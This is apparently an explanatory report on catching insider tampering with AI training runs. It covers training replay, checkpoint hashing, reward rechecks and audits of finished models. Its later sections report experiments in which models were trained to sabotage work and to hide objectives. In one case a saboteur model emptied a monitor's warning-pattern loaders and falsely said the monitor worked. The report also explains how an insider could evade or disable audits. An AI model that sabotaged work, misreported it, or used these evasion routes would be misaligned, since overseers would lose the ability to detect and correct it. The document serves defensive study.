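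The launch system can automatically record a list of file hashes for each job. If 30 researchers each start 20 jobs a day, that makes 600 lists a day, and nobody will read them all. But when a job starts to fail, an engineer can compare its list with the last healthy job's and see which files changed.

Automatic records are less useful against a subtle change to the reward, such as a lower safety weight. Every legitimate adjustment also changes the hash of the settings file, so a new hash would not look suspicious. Whoever signs the reward settings for a major run therefore needs to see the old and new values, not just the hashes.

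## Can repeating part of the training expose tampering?

File hashes miss changes made only in a program's memory. Replay can catch them because it checks what the program computed. In a replay, an engineer loads an old checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training on other machines, and compares the new weights with the ones the original run saved.

### Rerunning a segment

Replay requires the original run to save checkpoints regularly and record, in order, which examples each process read. The steps between two checkpoints form a segment. A team that does not run the training replays a segment by starting separate machines from a clean system image, loading the segment's first checkpoint and feeding in the recorded batches. It then compares its final weights with the next checkpoint.

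Restarting training from a checkpoint requires more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else the checkpoint must contain, including AdamW's two running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. A record of the batches is just as important, because without it nobody could replay a run whose sampler took its seed from the clock, as the former colleagues allege happened at ByteDance.

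Replay can expose even an edit that does little damage. Doubling every gradient, for instance, hardly changes AdamW's steps. But a clean replay starts from doubled values of m and √v and adds normal gradients. Under PyTorch's default settings, m returns to normal within a few dozen steps, while v takes thousands. If gradients are steady, the replayed steps therefore shrink to about half the recorded size, and the resulting weights don't match the recorded ones.

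Replaying part of the training cannot expose sabotage that delays a run without corrupting its weights. For example, if a process skips its turn and hangs the job, the job restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and the saved weights are correct.

### Why two honest runs differ

Even without tampering, the weights often don't match exactly, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which they finish can vary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese language model, often traces the problem to atomic additions, in which many threads add to the same number in whatever order they arrive. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), which describes GPU code for training,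 solves this by making the threads take turns or write to separate places first.

Differences in results between types of GPU are more persistent. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and settings. Results were repeatable on each type but differed across all three, because each type divides the work differently.

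The parallel layout, which is how a team spreads the model and data over its GPUs, also affects the result. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that a new layout changes the model but not its quality. With ordinary data loaders, changing the number of processes also changes the order of the batches. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoided this by fixing the sequence of batches before dividing it among the machines.

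Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes its own training text. *Detent* (2026) explains that the software generating the answers chooses its GPU code partly by how many requests it is handling. Different code can round numbers slightly differently, which can change one word and then every word after it. It is easier to save the answers and their rewards and replay only the weight update.

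A team can also tolerate small differences. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the error of a replay as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the starting point, w′ the recorded end and ŵ the replayed end. A perfect match gives 0. If the original run stepped uphill throughout a short segment, e is about 2, which is impossible to miss. But suppose a segment has 50 equal steps in the same direction and only one of them went the wrong way. Then e is just 0.04. For their image classifier, Nguyen and colleagues had to set the tolerance between 0.05 and 0.84, partly because they allowed ten times the largest error seen in honest replays. The single reversed step would have passed.

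### The price of exact repeatability

Fixing the order of every sum removes the need for a tolerance, but it slows training. One of the slowest parts is the backward pass through attention, the component that relates the words of a text to each other. *DASH* (2026) reports that the repeatable version in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program, loses up to 37.9% of its throughput. Better scheduling made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. For the newer FlashAttention-4, *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a loss of up to 25%.

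Xia and colleagues timed whole training steps while fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights. Making the training repeatable and keeping records together added 13.4% to the time per step for texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% for texts of 2,048. Hashing and saving checkpoints accounted for less than one percentage point of that.

These figures assume that the replay uses the same type of GPU and the same software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform, so a clean image has to contain the same PyTorch release as the original run.

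Making training repeatable across different types of hardware slows it far more. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the AI company Gensyn, trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, so that anyone can replay any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. On 48 GPUs, their software ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard PyTorch, or a seventh when it also hashed the model at every step. A developer worried about insiders doesn't need repeatability across hardware, because it can replay the training on the same type of GPU.

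Even the kind of repeatable training with the smaller slowdown is hard to justify as a precaution against sabotage alone. It would slow every run by 25%, which wastes as much computing as the hypothetical saboteur described earlier. However, *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeatable training from end to end with "minimal performance overhead" and recommends it for debugging. A developer that already trains this way would need extra computing only for the replays.

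A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because a faulty chip's silent errors can also cause one. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used repeatable training to study these errors by comparing faulty machines with healthy ones. If two clean machines produce the same result but it differs from the original run's, the next step is to run clean software on the original machine. This test may still miss intermittent hardware faults.

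### From proof-of-learning to refereed training

Most research on replay concerns a company that trains a model for a client or makes false claims about its own model, so the whole organisation may be dishonest. A developer with one dishonest employee has an easier task, because it already has the data, the weights and the right hardware. But it must keep that employee away from the replays, and the alleged saboteur at ByteDance attended the debugging meetings.

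*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating parts of training to settle who had trained a stolen model and to check work done by untrusted machines. The trainer saves weights and batch records, and a verifier repeats some segments and accepts small differences from the saved weights. To save time, the verifier can check only the largest updates, on the theory that a forger has to make large jumps in the weights.

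*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that exploit both shortcuts. A forger can hide false updates within the tolerance and influence which updates the verifier selects. An earlier attack needed loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, but the new ones worked more generally and took a fraction of the computation. An insider could exploit the same weaknesses by making only small changes, which would never be among the largest updates.

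Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for traces of the data in the model instead. A model is usually better at predicting text that it has just trained on, so they measured its memory of an example d as

M = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. Checking for this jump caught faked checkpoints and skipped data. It would probably also catch a fully reversed optimizer, since the model would get worse at the text it had just seen. But it misses small additions of data, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. The full method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

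Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance, even between different GPUs. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each layer, and records which way it rounded any number close to a rounding boundary. The auditor rounds those numbers the same way. In their GPT-2 experiment, the records took up about 20 MB per step.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which at least two trainers run the same job and a referee steps in if their results differ. The referee compares their checkpoint hashes and finds the first pair that doesn't match. The trainers then repeat the training just before that point with more closely spaced checkpoints, until they narrow the dispute to one step, and then to one operation. The referee repeats only that operation. With 20 checkpoints per round, each trainer reruns about 5% of the job. The method finds the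 correct result if at least one trainer is honest. Inside a company, two teams with separate administrators could act as the trainers, though paying for the same run twice makes sense only if the run is short and important.

| Work | Who might cheat | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Model thief, untrusted machine | Small image classifiers | Storage for frequent checkpoints |
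| Choi and colleagues | Developer hiding its data | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any replays |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training service | 117 million | Trainer 20–40% slower; auditor repeats the run 30–70% slower |
| Arun and colleagues | Training service | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | A second run; each 67% slower at 1 billion weights, 126% at 8 billion |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Publisher of an open model | 1.61 billion | About five times as long, before hashing |
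| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning service | 14 billion | 13–50% slower at 7 billion weights, plus replays |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Scientist faking a run | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining |

The three oldest schemes are mainly of historical interest because exact replay now works on much larger models. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Cryptographic proofs could replace replay, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

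### How many segments to replay

Replaying everything would double the cost of training, so a team has to choose. If a share s of the segments differs from what clean code would have produced, the chance that n random replays include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Share of segments altered | 50 replays | 300 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Almost 100% | 29 |
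| 1% | 39% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 2,995 |

The bottom row also applies to rare faults. Suppose an altered file is present during 1% of the segments but changes the program's behavior in only a tenth of those. In the rest, the replay matches. Replays can then catch the tampering in only 0.1% of all segments, so 300 replays will probably find nothing.

The damage from one bad step stays in the weights, but later segments still pass when repeated because each starts from the damaged checkpoint and continues correctly. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their method would catch a single altered segment, such as one used to plant a backdoor, only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

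Replay takes less computing when segments are shorter, because the number of segments that must be replayed doesn't depend on their length. In a run of 100,000 steps, replaying 300 segments of 100 steps takes 30% as much computing as the run itself, while replaying 300 segments of 10 steps takes 3%. But segments of 10 steps require 10,000 checkpoints. For a model with 70 billion weights, each checkpoint is 840 GB, so storing them all would take 8.4 million GB.

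Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by handling checkpoints in batches. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to the hashes of all the new checkpoints. A random draw then selects the training segments to check, and the trainer deletes the checkpoints that aren't needed for those checks. In their tests, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A language model may see most of its data only once, so its developer could do this every day instead of after each pass.

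The segments to check must be drawn after the hashes are recorded, or a saboteur would know which segments to leave alone. Fixing the number of checks is also risky, because a saboteur who has seen all the draws can tamper freely for the rest of the run. Giving every segment the same independent chance of being checked avoids this.

Using clues from the run to choose which steps to repeat can work better than choosing at random, but it can also work worse. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by sudden changes in the loss and by the size of the update. With a 7-billion-weight model, the top 15% of steps included 9 of 15 where they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where they had skipped the update. With a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates.

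ByteDance's team had a strong clue, because its loss kept jumping. The engineers would probably have learned more from using clean machines to replay the steps before a few of those jumps than from hundreds of random replays. If the jumps had disappeared, the engineers would have known to examine the original machines and everything installed on them.

The end of a run also deserves extra attention, because a planted behaviour is more likely to survive if little training follows it. Replaying all of the last 1% adds only 1% to the computation required.

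### Altered code in the official version

Replay tests how the code was executed and cannot reveal the intent behind it. If the replay uses the same altered code, it reproduces the tampering exactly. For example, if an insider changes the official reward function to give a bonus for mentioning a certain company, the clean image used for the replay will contain the bonus too. The replayed rewards will then equal the recorded ones, and the weights will match to the last bit.

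Xia and colleagues therefore say their method can't detect harmful data that a trainer has openly declared. Donaghy and colleagues likewise acknowledge that exact replay doesn't remove a model's biases. Replay's advantage is that investigators can be sure which data and code to search for those biases.

This limit applies to only some of the ByteDance allegations, none of which concerns a reward function. Repeating part of the training with clean PyTorch files would have exposed any wrong steps that the allegedly altered files caused. But it would have repeated the noise that reportedly entered the text encoder through the repository, unless the team had downloaded the encoder again.

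### Reference runs and matching copies

A reference run is a short job with a small model, fixed data and a fixed seed. The team already knows the correct loss at every step, and engineers can run the job in minutes on any machine before a large job starts. If the code gives the same results every time, a reversed optimizer changes the loss at the second step.

A short test will usually miss a rare fault, such as a process that occasionally skips its turn. Someone who knows about the test can also write an edit that does nothing when the model is small.

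Nguyen and colleagues use a full-length reference run, which explains most of their cost, and compare statistics instead of exact values. One of these is the effective signal, which measures how far the entries of a gradient point the same way:

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

where ḡ is the mean of the entries and σ their standard deviation. If someone reverses the sign of a random share s of the entries, η falls to about (1 − 2s)² times its normal value. Reversing 30% cuts it to 16%, and the check caught every such run. Reversing 10% leaves 64%, and the check missed most of those runs. By the same formula, reversing all of the signs leaves η unchanged, because (1 − 2)² = 1. This statistic would therefore miss a complete reversal like the one alleged at ByteDance, though an ordinary loss curve would show it if every process were affected.

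If only one process updates its weights in the direction that increases the loss, comparing the processes' copies of the model is a better test than repeating part of the training. When every process holds a full copy, the copies should normally stay identical, even if the run is not repeatable. A hash of each copy would show which process's copy differed, but it would have to be taken before a restart, which would erase the difference.

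Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash a model with 8 billion weights and its optimizer state on an Apple laptop chip. If each training step takes 5 seconds, hashing every 500 steps would add 0.6% to the training time. The method fails if every machine has the same edit, or if the run keeps only one copy of each weight. Many large runs, including Open-1B, split the model within a group of GPUs but repeat it across groups, so they have copies to compare.

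### Recomputing the rewards

For reinforcement learning, checking the rewards takes much less computation than replaying the training. The program saves each question, answer and reward, and a separate team scores a sample again with a trusted copy of the reward code. A verifier that follows fixed rules should give exactly the same score. A language model acting as judge may give slightly different scores, so the team has to look for consistent differences.

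A small sample is often enough, because one clear mismatch can start an investigation. If an altered function adds a bonus to 10% of answers, a random sample of 50 will include at least one affected answer 99.5% of the time. If the bonus applies to one answer in a thousand, a sample of 2,000 will include one 86% of the time. That sample is about 1% of the nearly 200,000 verifier calls in the formal-verification run described earlier.

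The log must contain the rewards that the optimizer used. Otherwise, an insider could record the correct score and train on a different one. Replaying a few updates from the logged rewards would expose this, because the resulting weights would not match those from the original run.

The trusted copy also has to come from a source the insider could not change. If the approved version already contains the hidden bonus, both copies will contain it. A second reward function, written by someone else from the same specification, could reveal the bonus, but answer parsers also give different results for many answers when nobody has tampered with them. The team would have to read the disputed answers and look for a shared feature unrelated to correctness, such as a company's name.

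## Can tests of the finished model reveal tampering that got through?

Auditors can test a finished model even if the developer kept none of the logs and checkpoints needed for replay. Their chance of finding tampering depends on whether it made the model worse overall, changed the model's behaviour across many subjects, or changed that behaviour only in rare conditions.

### Lower scores and changed behaviour

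Ordinary benchmarks can reveal that a model has become much worse. They exposed Hugging Face's repeated random seed. The edits alleged at ByteDance, to ordinary training code rather than reward functions, would probably have lowered scores too if a badly damaged run had finished.

Small losses in performance are harder to detect because nobody knows what the undamaged model would have scored. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that is right 75% of the time can easily score two percentage points higher or lower by chance.

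Broad changes in behaviour tend to appear when auditors ask about unrelated subjects, as happened in OpenAI's experiment with a grader that rewarded bad advice.

A narrow change may leave each individual answer looking normal. Suppose a model recommends one company's product in 22% of relevant answers, when an untampered version would do so in 20%. An auditor who suspected that company would need about 6,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. That many answers are easy to collect, but an auditor who had no suspect and tested 1,000 companies would get about 50 false alarms at that threshold. Ordinary training also shifts such preferences, so even a real difference would not prove tampering.

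### Four teams and a hidden objective

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a blind test of such audits. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents that described flaws in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws, and it also began to exploit others that it knew only from the documents.

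Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three found the objective by searching the training data, writing prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and using tools that analyse activity inside the network. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or training data and could only send the model messages as a customer would, did not find it.

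With one model and four teams, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the flaws. An insider who changes only the reward code leaves no such documents, so an auditor would need the reward code and the logged scores as well.

### A saboteur that made no effort to hide

Anthropic uses its current models to help build later ones, and it audits each new model before release, partly to check that the model would not sabotage this work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the audit would catch a model that did sabotage it.

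The researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code. They instructed the original model to sabotage Anthropic's work and collected its answers to real internal requests. They then removed the instructions and trained the new models on the answers alone, so that they learned to sabotage without being asked. They also trained one saboteur on documents that gave it a motive. They used two harmless models for comparison.

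The audit used Petri, a program that turns a short starting instruction into a long conversation with the model under test. About 700 instructions produced roughly 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

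The automated part would have caught only one of the three. Some transcripts from the other two contained open statements of intent to sabotage, and Petri's notes on those transcripts almost always flagged the problem. But the evidence didn't show up in the overall summary or the average scores. If five of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.02. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

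The harmless models in this test misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages less useful. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones.

The tests did not include models that had learned to conceal sabotage, that recognised an audit and behaved well during it, or that sabotaged work only slightly, in ways that looked like honest mistakes. The sabotaging models also sometimes damaged coding projects unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

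A model with a slightly altered reward could be harder to detect than any of the three, even without concealment. A reward bonus for mentioning a company can make the model do so habitually without having a plan, so an auditor may find no statement of intent.

### Automated auditors and interpretability tools

A much larger test shows how much the results of automated audits depend on how the hidden behaviour was trained into the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty, into four models by different methods. They also trained all the models not to confess.

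Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
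| Many opening phrases for the model's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool's success rate differed greatly between training methods. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the tool found it in 83% to 87% of investigations. The other half had learned from example conversations, and the overall average implies a success rate of about 31% for these. Altered reward code also reinforces examples of a behaviour rather than describing it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. But none of the 56 models learned its behaviour from an altered reward function.

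Even 31% overstates how well the auditor would do in a real audit. In the experiment, every model was known to have a planted behaviour, while a real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. The experiment also didn't penalise the auditor for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong, but in a real audit somebody would have to investigate all ten.

Interpretability tools, which read or change the activity inside a network, helped less than the best prompting methods. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained from conversations. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use, so a more capable auditor might succeed more often with the same tools.

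Newer methods look promising, but the evidence for them is still narrow. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test, using a method that retrains only a limited set of weights. The researchers screened 13 models and kept those that showed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts chosen to trigger it, so the result doesn't cover weak behaviours. The sample is also small enough that a method that worked on only two-thirds of such models would still succeed on all seven about 6% of the time.

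Anthropic has also trained add-ons, called introspection adapters, that make a model report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. They worked on models that had learned their behaviours in very different ways. They could be well suited to detecting the effects of altered rewards, because the auditor would not have to guess which behaviours to ask about.

### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is good evidence against a common behaviour but almost no evidence against a rare one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody tampered with a model, then runs 2,100 test conversations and sees nothing wrong.

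| How often the planted behaviour appears | Chance that the audit includes it | Suspicion after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 0.81% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The table overstates how well the audit would work, because it assumes that the auditor recognises the behaviour whenever it appears and that the conversations are independent, although groups of them share a starting instruction. If the behaviour needs a secret password, no realistic number of random conversations will trigger it. A rare behaviour can still do plenty of harm. If it appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day would show it about 10,000 times a day.

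Auditors can improve these odds by searching for misbehavior instead of sampling at random, but then it is hard to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic warns that its estimates of this rate depend on which scenarios the search found. One model may look better than another only because the search missed the scenarios where it misbehaves.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the broadest public argument from such evidence. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. One of its eight main claims concerns deliberately engineered misalignment, the case closest to insider tampering. The report argues for this claim in less than a page, on the grounds that a capable backdoor would be hard to plant without detection and that few people would want to plant one.

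In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

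A model's limited abilities are a good reason to doubt that it could cause a catastrophe, but an insider could still have tampered with it in smaller ways, such as by biasing it towards one company's products.

METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in the spring, in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and to the risk that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests. Several weeks of public use without a major incident also reassured METR, but that record doesn't rule out a slight bias, which would not cause an incident.

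### An insider who knows the audit

All these figures depend on the person who tampered not having planned around the audit. An insider who has read the 700 starting instructions can choose a behaviour that none of them is likely to bring out. One who can run the audit privately can keep trying changes until one passes, as with an automated code reviewer.

The insider may also be able to train the model to do well on the audit itself. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks those companies report. That can happen without bad intent, so a deliberate attempt would be hard to distinguish from ordinary practice.

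Someone who can edit the audit's code can disable the audit instead of fooling it, sometimes with a small edit. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, one saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other models. It made the functions that load the warning patterns return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was working. The same edit to an audit would produce a clean result for every model.

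A team can guard against tampering with the audit itself by giving the audit code separate owners and regularly running a model known to sabotage through the audit. If that model passes, the audit is broken. The auditor should also compare the hash of the tested model with that of the released one, because otherwise an insider could submit a clean copy for testing.

### Outside auditors and secret tests

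Outside auditors don't depend on the people they are checking, and their requests can expose gaps that the developer missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

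Access determines how much an outside auditor can add. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not change their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, under a newer arrangement, six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. The company also gave up its veto over their risk analysis.

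Such access requires the developer to trust more people with its secrets, and unless the access is read-only, the auditors could tamper with a model. The public may also see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and how much its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

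A secret test set can help guard against an insider who knows how the audit works. A separate team or an outside group writes the scenarios and keeps them from everyone who works on training. Writing 2,000 scenarios at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. Because the scenarios are secret, other researchers could not check their quality.

The test questions may also not stay secret after their first use. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions pass through its logs, where an insider may be able to read them before the next model is trained. The auditors can avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but then the developer has to give them a copy of the weights and trust them to protect it from theft.
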